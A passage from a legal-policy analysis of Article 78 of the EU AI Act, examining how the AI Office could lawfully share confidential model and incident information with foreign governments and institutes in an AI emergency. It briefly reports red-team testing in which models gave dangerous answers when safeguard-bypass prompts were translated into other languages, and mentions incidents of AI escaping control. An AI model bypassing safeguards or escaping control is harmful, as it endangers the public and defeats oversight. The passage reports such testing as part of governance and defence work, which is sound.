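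| Recipients outside the EU | "Regulatory authorities" | "Regulatory authorities" | "Relevant authorities" |
| Conditions for the exchange | An arrangement | Necessity, compliance with trade agreements, and an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality | Necessity, and an arrangement guaranteeing adequate protection |

The AI Act sets the strictest requirements of the three for sending confidential information abroad, even though it covers the products most likely to cause an international emergency.

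### Whether CAISI or AISI is a "regulatory authority"

The Act does not define "regulatory authority", so it is open to argument whether a testing institute without enforcement powers can qualify.

The argument in the institutes' favour is that their work resembles the AI Office's. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared AISI with the AI Office and found a large overlap: both develop tests for general-purpose models, evaluate capabilities (though the AI Office was only expected to at the time) and watch for unforeseen risks. The Commission also treats the institutes as counterparts. The AI Office belongs to their international network and was one of three members that ran the network's tests of AI agents' cybersecurity skills (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

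EU courts also interpret laws by their purpose. If only a body with enforcement powers counts, paragraph 5 does not cover any US federal body that specialises in frontier models, even though most of the leading developers are based in the United States. The drafters can hardly have wanted that result. They probably never considered the question, since Britain set up the first of the institutes only weeks before negotiations on the Act ended.

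But the ordinary meaning of "regulatory authority", a body that regulates, supports the opposite reading. In the same comparison, Thurnherr and colleagues give AISI a plain "No" on both supervising the application of rules and investigating infringements, and give the AI Office a "Yes" on both. Paragraph 4 of Article 78 uses the broader phrase "relevant authorities" for bodies inside the EU, which suggests that the drafters chose "regulatory authorities" in paragraph 5 deliberately. The same legislators wrote "relevant authorities of third countries" into the Cyber Resilience Act a few months later. EU courts also tend to read exceptions narrowly, and paragraph 5 is an exception to a duty of secrecy.

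The narrow reading is stronger. A court might accept AISI or CAISI as a recipient after a real emergency, but an official should not rely on that.

The US and British institutes are not regulators, but neither is a separate legal entity, and both belong to departments that regulate. The US Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, and the British science department makes regulations under the Online Safety Act. Paragraph 5 does not require the recipient to regulate AI in particular, so the AI Office could address the file to the department, under an arrangement that lets only the institute's staff read it. However, a court may decide that the department is only passing the file on to the institute, especially if the department's regulators never look at it.

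South Korea's science ministry would easily qualify as a regulatory authority. In the US, the state regulators who will enforce New York's RAISE Act fit that term better than any federal institute does. But it would be odd for the EU to warn New York State about a national security threat before warning the US federal government.

### Warnings under paragraph 4

Paragraph 4 preserves the "rights or obligations" of the Commission and member states to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". If this includes cooperation with countries outside the EU, the AI Office could warn any government, even one with which it has no arrangement.

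The wording gives that view some support. Paragraph 4 mentions no geographical limit, and it overrides paragraphs 1 to 3, which contain the duty of secrecy. Paragraph 5 only grants a permission, and one could argue that nobody needs it once paragraph 4 has removed the prohibition. The drafters also added the words about cross-border cooperation, which appear in neither the medical devices law nor the Cyber Resilience Act.

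Reading paragraph 4 as permission to send confidential warnings abroad has several problems. It leaves existing rights "not affected" but creates no new ones, so the Commission would have to find a right to warn foreign governments elsewhere, and no other article of the AI Act grants one for general-purpose models. "Cross-border" also usually means between member states in this area of law. In the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, as published by EUR-Lex (2024), the chapter called "Cross-border mutual assistance" deals only with requests from one member state to another. Article 35 of that regulation covers cooperation with non-EU countries and ties exchanges of information to agreements. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page, which reproduces the AI Act's explanation of these confidentiality rules, likewise refers to cooperation "on Union and national level". Finally, if paragraph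 4 already let the Commission send confidential information anywhere as a warning, the conditions in paragraph 5 would be almost pointless.

Article 78(4) probably does not permit sending a warning that contains confidential information to a country without a confidentiality arrangement. But Article 78 protects only confidential information, so the AI Office can send any government a warning that contains none. For example, "Model X can find and exploit flaws in widely used industrial control systems without human help; disconnect the following equipment" contains no trade secret. Such a warning may still harm the company's reputation, and the AI Office must consider whether it would give attackers ideas. It should also check that readers cannot work out a secret from the advice.

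### Substitutes for the missing emergency exception

EU law makes exceptions for urgent transfers in other fields. The General Data Protection Regulation lets an organisation send personal data to a country without adequate protection if important public interests require it, or to protect someone's life when that person cannot consent. Article 78 has no similar exception. A danger to thousands of people helps to show that a transfer is necessary, but there must still be a confidentiality arrangement, and the recipient must still be a regulator rather than a testing institute.

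The most reliable substitute for a confidentiality arrangement is the company's consent. Article 78 does not mention consent, but the better view is that a company can waive secrecy that exists for its own benefit. In merger control, companies regularly sign waivers that let the Commission discuss their confidential documents with competition authorities in the US and elsewhere. Paragraph 5 could still be read strictly to require an arrangement even when the company agrees.

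The provider's consent cannot waive the secrecy owed to an outside evaluator, a customer whose network the model damaged, or a government that classified part of the file. Nor does it release the AI Office from its duty to protect public security or an investigation. Consent must also be freely given. A company may agree to a request only because the supervisor making it can fine the company, so the AI Office should keep the request separate from any enforcement case and say in writing that refusal will carry no penalty.

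The consent form should name the document, the government and the body that will receive it, and state what that body may use the document for and whether it may pass it on. A general statement such as "We agree to international cooperation" would not be enough, because a company might gladly let AISI have a report but object to the same report reaching the White House through an exchange between allies.

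Often the company can send the document directly. Article 78 restricts the AI Office and others who apply the Act, while a provider may generally share its own secrets with anyone. If OpenAI emails its incident report to AISI, the AI Office's duty of confidentiality does not apply. However, AISI cannot be sure it has received the same version as the AI Office. The Office could ask the company to include the document's digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file). With the company's agreement, the Office could then confirm that the fingerprint matches its own copy.

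Paragraph 1 lifts the protection of trade secrets in the four cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (Directive 2016/943): exercising freedom of expression and information, revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest, disclosures by workers to their representatives, and protecting "a legitimate interest recognised by Union or national law".

The wrongdoing exception could apply to a provider that had hidden a serious incident from the AI Office, but not to one that had followed every rule and still built a dangerous model. The legitimate-interest exception is far broader, since EU law certainly recognises an interest in preventing mass casualties. On a generous reading, it would let the AI Office send nearly any confidential information abroad in an emergency.

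That reading is too broad, because if any legitimate interest were enough, the Commission would never need an arrangement under paragraph 5. Article 5 of the directive is also a defence in civil lawsuits. It sets out when courts must dismiss a trade-secret claim and gives public bodies no powers. The directive leaves disclosures by EU institutions to the rules that govern those institutions, which here means Article 78. The exception also removes only the protection for trade secrets, so the duties to protect security, investigations and classified information still apply. The drafters did not copy the simple public-interest exception from the medical devices law, although they could have.

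This makes the directive a weak basis for planning a transfer. But it might help the Commission defend itself if it had sent a limited file to stop an attack and a company then sued for damages.

**National security powers.** Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. The intelligence services of France, Germany or the Netherlands can share their own findings on a dangerous model with American or British partners under their national laws. If a French agency tests a model itself, Article 78 does not stop it from sharing the results. The Commission has no national security power, so it cannot use this route directly.

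The case is harder when a member state learned of the danger through the AI Act. National authorities may already have the information, because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to them. But when they apply the Act, Article 78 binds them, and paragraph 5 sets the same conditions for them as for the Commission. The Court of Justice has also held, in *Privacy International* (2020), that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. If the AI Office gave a file to a friendly intelligence service to forward to Washington, both would be evading paragraph 5.

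However, a member state does not have to ignore what it knows. In a 1992 competition case about Spanish banks, the Court held that national authorities could not use information from the Commission's files as evidence in their own cases, but did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" about it and could treat it as a reason to open their own inquiry. By analogy, a security service that hears of a dangerous model could run its own tests and share the results. This is probably lawful, but it duplicates work when time is short, and the service may not have the necessary access to the model.

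### The implementing regulation of July 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how the European Commission evaluates general-purpose models and conducts cases that may end in a fine. Two of its provisions could be mistaken for the missing emergency powers.

Article 9(6) allows the Commission to disclose information that a company claims is confidential if the information is not confidential, or if there is an "overriding interest in its disclosure". The Commission must tell the company and give it a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision to disclose the information, but it must wait at least a week after notifying the company of that decision before disclosing.

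It is doubtful whether Article 9(6) governs transfers to foreign authorities at all. Its wording gives some support for applying it to them, because it does not specify who may receive the information and, unlike Article 9(1), is not limited to proceedings that the Commission has opened. A government facing a cyberattack also has an interest in disclosure.

The context suggests a much narrower reading. The regulation is based on two powers in the AI Act, one to set rules for evaluations and one to set procedures for fines. Article 9 is in a chapter on procedural safeguards, and its recital is about giving an accused company access to the Commission's file so that it can defend itself. Article 9(1) protects only what the Commission obtains for proceedings it has formally opened, which excludes most Model Reports and incident reports. Most importantly, an implementing regulation cannot relax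 the law it implements, so if Article 78(5) of the AI Act requires an arrangement, Article 9(6) cannot remove that requirement.

Article 9(6) is therefore best treated as a procedure for settling disputes over confidentiality rather than a separate power to send confidential information abroad. Its first part is still useful because the Commission can share a finding with any government once it determines that the finding is not confidential. The Commission can also require a company to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a non-confidential version of a document, and it may treat the information as non-confidential if the company fails to do so. If the Commission obtains non-confidential versions in advance, it could share them as soon as an emergency begins.

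The company may also have a right to be heard even if Article 9(6) does not apply. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986), the Court of Justice ruled that before the Commission shows business secrets to a complainant, it must hear the company, adopt a reasoned decision and give the company time to go to court. In *SEP* (1994), the Court extended similar protection to a Dutch electricity company that feared the Commission would pass its gas contract to the Dutch government, which had a stake in a competing supplier. An AI company would be in a similar position if its secrets might reach a government that backs a domestic rival. The Commission could argue that a transfer under a proper confidentiality arrangement is different and that a catastrophe leaves no time for a hearing. Even then, it would be wise to give the company a few hours' notice, unless it might use that time to destroy evidence.

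In urgent cases, Article 5(3) allows the Commission to order interim measures against a provider before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must first find, prima facie (at first sight), that the provider has infringed the Act, so the measures may not cover a dangerous model from a company that complies with the law.

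These measures bind the provider but do not allow the Commission to disclose anything. Because the list of possible measures is open-ended, the Commission might try ordering a provider to warn foreign governments itself, but a court could well find that this goes beyond protecting the EU market. The Commission can at least announce that it has blocked a model, which would alert every government without revealing any code.

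Another possible route is for the Commission to appoint staff of a foreign institute as independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The regulation does not expressly exclude this, and it would let AISI's testers examine a dangerous model with access that the provider would not give them voluntarily. However, the Commission must consider any contracts between an expert and the provider in at least the previous 12 months, and AISI works closely with several of the leading companies. Even if AISI's staff were appointed, Article 3 would oblige them to respect both Article 78 and Article 339 TFEU, so they could not report their findings to the UK government.

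### A decision sequence for a given document

An official deciding whether to send a particular document to a particular government can work through these steps in order. Someone judging a past transfer can use them as a checklist.

1. Find out whether the other government already has the document. If it doesn't, ask the provider to send its own copy. If the provider does so promptly, the AI Office need not send anything.
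2. Mark the facts that are not confidential, either because they are public or because no interest that deserves protection requires their secrecy. Put them in a warning without secrets, check that the warning would not help an attacker, and send it. It needs no arrangement, and it should not wait for the remaining steps.
3. Look in the rest for anything that the provider has no right to release: dangerous technical detail, classified passages, evidence from an open investigation, personal data, and secrets belonging to evaluators or customers. Remove it, or get permission from whoever can give it. Some of it, such as a working recipe for a pathogen, should stay in Brussels whatever anyone agrees to.
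4. If a national authority in the EU supplied any part of the document, consult that authority.
5. Apply Article 78(5). If the Commission has an arrangement with the country that guarantees adequate confidentiality, the recipient is a regulatory authority, the transfer is necessary and no trade agreement forbids it, send the document. Record the reasons, including how the transfer helps to protect people in the EU.
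6. If any of those conditions fails, ask the provider for written consent that names the document, the recipient and the permitted uses. If the provider agrees, send the document on exactly those terms.
7. If the provider refuses or does not answer in time, keep the document and update the warning as new facts emerge. If there are signs that the provider has broken the Act, consider interim measures against it. Nobody should send the document on the strength of paragraph 4 or the trade-secret exceptions without written advice from the Commission's Legal Service and a decision by someone senior enough to defend it in court.

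## Checking the cooperation agreements that exist or are proposed

The EU's known AI agreements with other governments cover research, testing methods and best practice. The one with Singapore comes closest to the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78(5) requires, but Singapore mentions no protection for company secrets in its account of the agreement. The British and American institutes work together much more closely, under an agreement that does not include the EU.

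The AI Office needs no legal authorisation to send a warning that contains no confidential information, but the EU's agreements still help because they show the Office whom to contact. Cyber incident response teams also have their own channel for urgent warnings, and several governments want to build a new one for AI.

### The EU's own agreements

The AI Office has only a dialogue with the United States. The two sides committed to it in April 2024, mainly to exchange scientific information, according to a joint statement published by USTR, the US trade office. The first session took place in Washington on 11 July 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) lists the topics as watermarks for AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure and "AI for societal good", which in practice meant weather modelling. Discussing weather modelling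 doesn't require a confidentiality arrangement, and the announcement doesn't mention one.

The dialogue has no legal force, and it is unclear whether it is still active. Since 2024 the US has changed presidents, the institute has dropped "safety" from its name, and one of its official tasks is now to resist foreign regulation of American companies.

The administrative arrangement with Singapore, dated 20 November 2024, is more substantial. The head of the Commission's digital department signed it with the most senior official in Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) lists six areas of cooperation: information exchange, joint testing of general-purpose models, tools and benchmarks, standards, safety research, and views on new trends.

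An administrative arrangement is a working agreement between officials. The European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) names "the Commission services", meaning the Commission's departments, as the signatory, so this arrangement is almost certainly not a treaty. That does not by itself disqualify it under Article 78(5), which requires only an "arrangement".

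The main problem is the arrangement's content. Its information exchange covers expertise and best practices, and may extend to universities, think tanks and companies. Sharing that widely is sensible for a paper on benchmarks but would be alarming for a Model Report. Joint testing could involve a developer's secrets, but MDDI mentions no rules for handling them. An official who wanted to rely on the arrangement would first have to find a confidentiality clause in the signed text.

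The EU's arrangement with Singapore covers the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority as well as its testing institute. The authority regulates telecoms and media, so it fits the words "regulatory authority" far better than AISI or CAISI does. Adding a confidentiality annex to this arrangement might be the Commission's quickest way to get one that meets Article 78(5), and it would set a precedent for larger partners.

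The arrangement still seems to be in place, though not very active. In MDDI's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* of the EU–Singapore Digital Partnership Council, both sides reaffirmed their "willingness to implement" it, a modest commitment given that they had already signed it.

The EU also has digital partnerships with Japan (2022), South Korea (2022) and Canada (2023). These are political declarations with general promises to cooperate on AI. In December 2025 the Commission and Canada added a memorandum on AI, mostly about adoption and infrastructure.

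The UK is the obvious partner, but in March 2025 Thurnherr and colleagues were still proposing a memorandum of understanding between the AI Office and the UK's AISI as a starting point for coordinating their evaluations. Anyone planning a transfer to the UK or Australia should ask the Commission whether it has since signed a suitable agreement, because officials can make administrative arrangements without publishing them.

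### The international network of AI institutes

The AI Office also belongs to the international network of AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST listed the initial members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, with the US as the first chair. The network therefore included every likely recipient of a European file. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and the UK became its coordinator.

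The Commission described the network as a forum for "bringing together technical expertise" (quoted in TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). The network's joint testing exercises fit that description.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a pilot whose results the members reviewed in San Francisco. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a text it was given. Small differences in method, and even in where an institute hosted the model, affected the results. Anyone who receives another government's test scores in an emergency could therefore misread them without a description of how the testers got them.

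In the second exercise, institutes tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Human reviewers and other AI models judged the answers. The models' safety varied with the language and the type of harm, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

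The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity skills. The AI Office helped run the cybersecurity part. The participants focused more on how to test agents properly than on the scores.

Anyone can download the models tested in the first two exercises, so the institutes didn't need a developer's secrets to test them. The network has published methods and results rather than company files. Membership is based on a joint mission statement that doesn't oblige anyone to keep secrets, so the network cannot serve as a confidentiality arrangement.

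Shared methods can make it unnecessary to share some of the files, though. If the AI Office and AISI already use the same test of whether a model can attack industrial control systems, each can run it with the access it has, and they need to compare only their conclusions. The AI Office would still have to check that its conclusion is not confidential, but one sentence is much easier to clear than a 200-page report. This works only if AISI has access to the model, which may depend on the company in an emergency.

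### Agreements that leave out the EU

The UK and the US signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024, which AISI summarises as an agreement to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and transfer staff. According to the press release, reproduced in WKGC's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two countries will also share "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models. None of the EU agreements described above provides for this much cooperation.

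The two institutes have used it to test OpenAI's o1 together before the model's release, and in 2025 they reported joint work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the companies provided in-depth access to their models, "including non-public tooling and safeguard details".

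Article 78 would stop the AI Office from forwarding details of safeguards. AISI received such details from the companies themselves, so no government had to decide whether it could pass them on. This is the best evidence that direct disclosure by the provider works. But the companies volunteered for a project that would improve their products, and they may be less forthcoming about a model that has just attacked someone.

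The UK's partnership with Canada began in May 2024, and the two governments renewed it on 13 October 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promise regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and emerging risks, and say they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They will also improve their information-sharing arrangements, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

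The EU is not a member of the Five Eyes, so Canada may receive British findings about a model while the AI Office never sees them. AISI can also pass sensitive reports to American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies. Before any European file is sent to AISI, the Commission would have to settle whether AISI may share it with those agencies.

The UK also made an agreement with Australia in 2026. Rahmat Lim's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to strengthen global AI safety and governance* (2024) reported that the UK had signed one with Singapore in November 2024, two weeks before the EU did. AISI therefore has partners in most of the countries whose governments the AI Office would want to warn. If the AI Office could give only one government a full file in time, AISI's contacts would be a good reason to choose the UK, provided the terms allowed AISI to pass on the essential facts.

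| Agreement | Form | What the parties share | Terms for company secrets | Still active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US, July 2024 | Dialogue | Scientific information | None announced | Unclear |
| EU–Singapore, November 2024 | Administrative arrangement | Best practice, tests, research | None announced | Both sides have reaffirmed it |
| International network, November 2024 | Joint mission statement | Test methods and results | No duty of secrecy | Yes, under a new name |
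| UK–US, April 2024 | Memorandum | Tests, research, model access, staff | Companies have supplied secrets directly | Joint testing reported in 2025 |
| UK–Canada, May 2024 | Partnership | Capabilities, risks, evaluation methods | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Renewed in October 2026 |

### How closely the AI Office and AISI could work together

The most detailed proposal for the missing EU–UK link is the policy brief by Thurnherr and colleagues, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They sort the two offices' possible joint work into four levels of engagement:

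- **Collaboration** means that staff from both offices solve a common problem together.
- **Coordination** means that each office adapts its work to the other's, to make results compatible and avoid duplication.
- **Communication** means that they inform each other without expecting the other to change what it does.
- **Separation** means that they act independently because the information is sensitive, their priorities differ or cooperation would cost too much.

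The paper suggests ways to handle incident reporting at every level. The offices could build a common registry, align their definitions of an incident, and tell each other about incidents that companies report at home. But they should separately monitor "highly sensitive incidents", such as cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. They would also keep risk estimates based on proprietary data separate, along with evaluations that need sensitive information or special access to a model.

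This would keep most of a Model Report in Brussels. The reasoning is sound in normal times, because every additional copy is another that could be stolen. However, the brief also gives "heightened urgency" as a reason for collaboration, the closest of the four levels. A capability emergency is both urgent and highly sensitive, and the brief, which is not mainly about emergencies, doesn't explain which should count for more.

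It seems better to apply the levels to individual pieces of information than to whole activities. If the AI Office found that a model could break into hospital networks, it could communicate this immediately, coordinate with AISI on who tests the next version, and keep the working attack code to itself.

The brief also mentions that AISI holds companies' proprietary information, while the AI Office is a regulator. This difference makes a fair exchange harder to arrange. Companies give AISI access voluntarily, and some might stop if their test results reached an authority that can fine them. AISI may therefore be more willing to receive files than to send them. The Commission would have to decide whether to accept a one-way arrangement, and for a real emergency it probably should.

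### Warnings between cyber incident response teams

If the emergency is a cyberattack, EU countries can already share information through a channel that needs no AI agreement. NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires every member state to have a computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Under Article 10, these teams may build relationships with national teams outside the EU and exchange relevant information with them, including personal data where EU data protection law allows it. Article 10 does not require the kind of confidentiality arrangement described in Article 78(5) of the AI Act, and the recipient doesn't have to be a regulator.

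If an AI agent breaks into a European cloud company and the incident is significant, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours of noticing it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The national team could then work out what other potential victims need to know, such as which flaw the agent exploited, which addresses it used and how to block it, and alert other teams in the EU and its counterparts in London, Washington or Tokyo. Organisations outside the directive's scope can report voluntarily.

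The sender usually labels the message under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings mentioned in NIS2. Red restricts the message to the individual recipients. Amber lets them share it within their organisations and, where necessary, with their clients. Green lets them share it with their wider professional community, and clear allows publication. The labels are a convention rather than a law, and teams respect them largely because a team that leaks stops receiving useful warnings.

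The 24-hour deadline is shorter than the five days that the Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. The information also comes from the victim, so it doesn't fall under Article 78 just because the AI Office later receives the developer's account of the same events. A CSIRT may be able to tell the British that an AI agent is attacking cloud companies before the AI Office knows which model is responsible.

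The channel is narrow, however. NIS2 limits the exchange of business secrets with other authorities to what is necessary for applying the directive, and requires the exchange to be proportionate and to preserve confidentiality. That might cover the technical details of an attack, but probably not a developer's Model Report, its plans for the next six months or its scaling laws. Incident response teams are also the wrong recipients for a finding about pathogens.

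The AI Office is not a CSIRT, and it cannot avoid Article 78 by asking one to forward a confidential file. It can give CSIRTs a warning that contains no secrets and ask them to distribute it, which may be the fastest way to reach the people who disconnect equipment. The AI Office should agree on a template and a contact person with the CSIRTs beforehand, since a duty officer may not know what to do with a message about a language model.

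The EU's 2020 trade and cooperation agreement with the UK also lets CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' networks, exchange information with the UK's national response team on attack methods, general threats and vulnerabilities. The exchange is voluntary and needs approval from CERT-EU's board. NIS2 allows the EU to make agreements for other countries to join some activities of its network of response teams, but negotiating one would take far too long in an emergency.

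### The bodies that governments have proposed

In 2026, governments issued several proposals for sharing information about dangerous AI. In September, leaders at the UN General Assembly published a joint call for more control of frontier models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists signatories from 20 countries, plus Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

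The leaders call for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" but don't specify what a report would contain or who could read it. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

An official who proposes sharing an incident report can point out that the Commission's president, von der Leyen, signed the call for shared reporting. The call does not help with Article 78(5), however, because it does not guarantee confidentiality. The first list of signatories included Australia, Canada and Singapore, but not the UK, Japan, South Korea or the US, which was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

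The UK and Japan did sign a later text, the Paris Declaration of 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list includes three EU countries but not the Commission.

The signatories commit to sharing information and giving early warning, with rapid alert systems that build on existing cybersecurity arrangements. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, incidents in which AI escapes control, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". These signals could include near misses and test results, which reach the AI Office rather slowly under the EU's own rules. Information could pass between companies and governments, or from one government to another.

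The declaration could make provider consent easier to obtain. OpenAI has publicly accepted that governments should share information about serious incidents, so it would look awkward refusing to let the AI Office send an incident report to the UK government. But OpenAI has not consented to the transfer of any particular document.

The French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), and this criticism seems fair. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) noted that enforcement was unclear and that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Governments have also promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they could still decide that it wouldn't.

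Canada wants a permanent body to evaluate models before their release. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed such a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts in September, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The board did not yet exist on 3 December, when Solomon said that something had to be set up very quickly, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026).

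Prime Minister Mark Carney has compared the proposed technology board to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for weaknesses in the financial system. The Commission is a member, but the board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations. A technology board on the same model would give officials a regular place to discuss dangerous models without giving any of them a right to the AI Office's files.

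The board could do more if its founders wrote secrecy rules into its charter. Article 78(5) allows multilateral as well as bilateral arrangements, so a single text could cover Canada, Japan, the UK and others. The recipients would still have to be those countries' regulatory authorities, so the board itself would not qualify. But if companies gave the board access to test their models, its findings would not come from the AI Office, and Article 78 would be much less of an obstacle to sharing them. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges EU leaders to back the Canadian plan.

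The British proposal is the newest and the least detailed. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced that the UK would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Disclosure could mean that companies publish a summary, report to their own government or report to several governments. Only reporting to several governments would give other countries the information that the AI Office receives.

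The G20 has the advantage of including the EU, the US and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the UK needs both the US and China to take part. Such a broad group may agree on when to announce an incident, but its members are unlikely to trust one another with the evaluation results. The AI Office could reasonably support the compact as a way to share warnings, and negotiate separately with the few governments it would send a full file to.

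## Drawing up a confidentiality arrangement that the AI Act accepts

The EU has not announced an AI agreement with the secrecy terms that Article 78(5) requires, so the Commission would have to draft one. The quickest form is probably an administrative arrangement like the one with Singapore. Commission departments already use such non-binding texts to exchange trade secrets about medicines and unpublished warnings about consumer products. The Commission should also get approval from the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, for an arrangement with the US or the UK. Either arrangement could let intelligence agencies read the files, which is hard to describe as routine administration.

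### Who may sign

The EU has three kinds of instrument for dealing with another government, according to its *Reply to the questionnaire on the practice of States and international organisations* (2024).

| Instrument | Who approves it | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| International agreement under Article 218 TFEU | The Council opens the talks, authorises signature and concludes the agreement, after consulting Parliament or obtaining its consent | Yes |
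| Non-binding instrument on behalf of the EU | The Council endorses it, then the Commission signs | No |
| Administrative arrangement | The Commission or one of its departments; a commissioner or senior official signs | No |

The Commission has twice lost in court over these limits. One case concerned a competition agreement that it signed with the US in 1991 on its own authority. In *France v Commission* (1994), the European Court of Justice held that the Commission's power to enforce competition rules inside the EU did not include a power to make treaties about them. By the same logic, the AI Office's exclusive authority over general-purpose models does not let the Commission sign a binding agreement on confidential AI information on its own.

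In *Council v Commission* (2016), case C-660/13, the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding agreement with Switzerland. Switzerland had offered 45 million francs to Croatia, a new EU member, and the Council had asked the Commission to discuss the terms. Two commissioners signed the resulting text in November 2013 without going back to the Council. The Commission argued that it was only carrying out a position the Council had already set. The Court held that signing even a non-binding agreement requires weighing the EU's interests against those of the other country, which is policy-making and therefore the Council's job. The earlier mandate did not authorise the signing, because nobody could have known the final text when the Council gave that mandate.

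It is less clear what a single Commission department may still sign. The Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), a note by the Council's lawyers, argues that the ruling covers any non-binding text whose content involves the EU, even if one department presents it as its own, and that the Council must approve both the start of talks and the signature. The institutions agreed on procedures for non-binding instruments in December 2017, but the EU's 2024 reply still treats administrative arrangements separately. One of its two examples is an exchange of non-public information about medicines with Switzerland. After the ruling, Commission directors-general also signed such texts with the US in 2017 and Canada in 2018.

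Past practice therefore supports letting a Commission department sign arrangements for technical exchanges. So does Article 78(5), which the Council and Parliament wrote expecting the Commission to conclude confidentiality arrangements. A department could reasonably sign an arrangement that sends incident reports to Singapore's regulator. But an arrangement that lets British or American security agencies read files on Mistral AI should go to the Council, since France would have an obvious interest in the terms.

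Skipping the Council would be risky. In the Swiss case the Court kept the deal in effect until the EU could adopt a valid decision, but it did so to avoid serious harm to relations with Switzerland. A provider suing over a leak could argue that the Commission had no valid arrangement when it sent the file.

The UK arrangement could be part of a larger package. Three days after the EU–UK summit of 20 November, Shepherd (2026) reported in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* on plans for closer cooperation on cybersecurity and AI. If those plans go ahead, including the confidentiality arrangement as an annex would give the Council one text to approve instead of two.

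### How regulators exchange secrets in other fields

In August 2017 the Commission, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signed a new confidentiality commitment. It let the FDA share its full inspection reports, including trade secrets, according to the EMA's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017).

The commitment consists of two short declarations, one from each side. The FDA's declaration covers files sent from the EU to the US, which is the direction the AI Office needs. The FDA promises not to publish them without either the owner's written permission or a written statement from the EU side that the information is no longer secret. For personal data, it needs permission from the person concerned.

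*EU-US MRA*, a trade notice about the commitment, dates the first EU-US confidentiality arrangements to 2003, but these did not allow a complete exchange that included trade secrets. The commitment came 14 years later, five months after a wider deal on inspections in March 2017. Even then, the FDA had to sign separately with each EU country before that country could see unredacted reports, as Brennan (2017) noted in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*.

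The form of the FDA's arrangement with its European partners would work well for AI, since it is brief, covers trade secrets and needs no treaty. The relationship behind it is harder to copy, because the FDA and its partners do much the same job and the FDA's commissioner had certified that the EU bodies had a "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. The AI Office and the foreign institutes would have to build a similar record of protecting secrets, perhaps by exchanging incident summaries before anyone sends a Model Report.

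**Competition.** The EU's competition agreement with the US shows the risk of relying on company consent. In letters attached to the *Agreement regarding the application of their competition laws*, the European Commission insisted that it could not give American authorities protected company information without "the express agreement of the source concerned". The US government and the Commission signed the agreement in 1991, but the Council had to conclude it again after the 1994 ruling.

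Companies that want approval for a merger have good reasons to sign a waiver, but a suspected cartel member does not. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2012) called the inability to exchange confidential information the "major deficiency" of agreements like the American one, especially in cartel cases. A provider whose model has just caused a disaster is more like the suspected cartel member, with little reason to sign a waiver.

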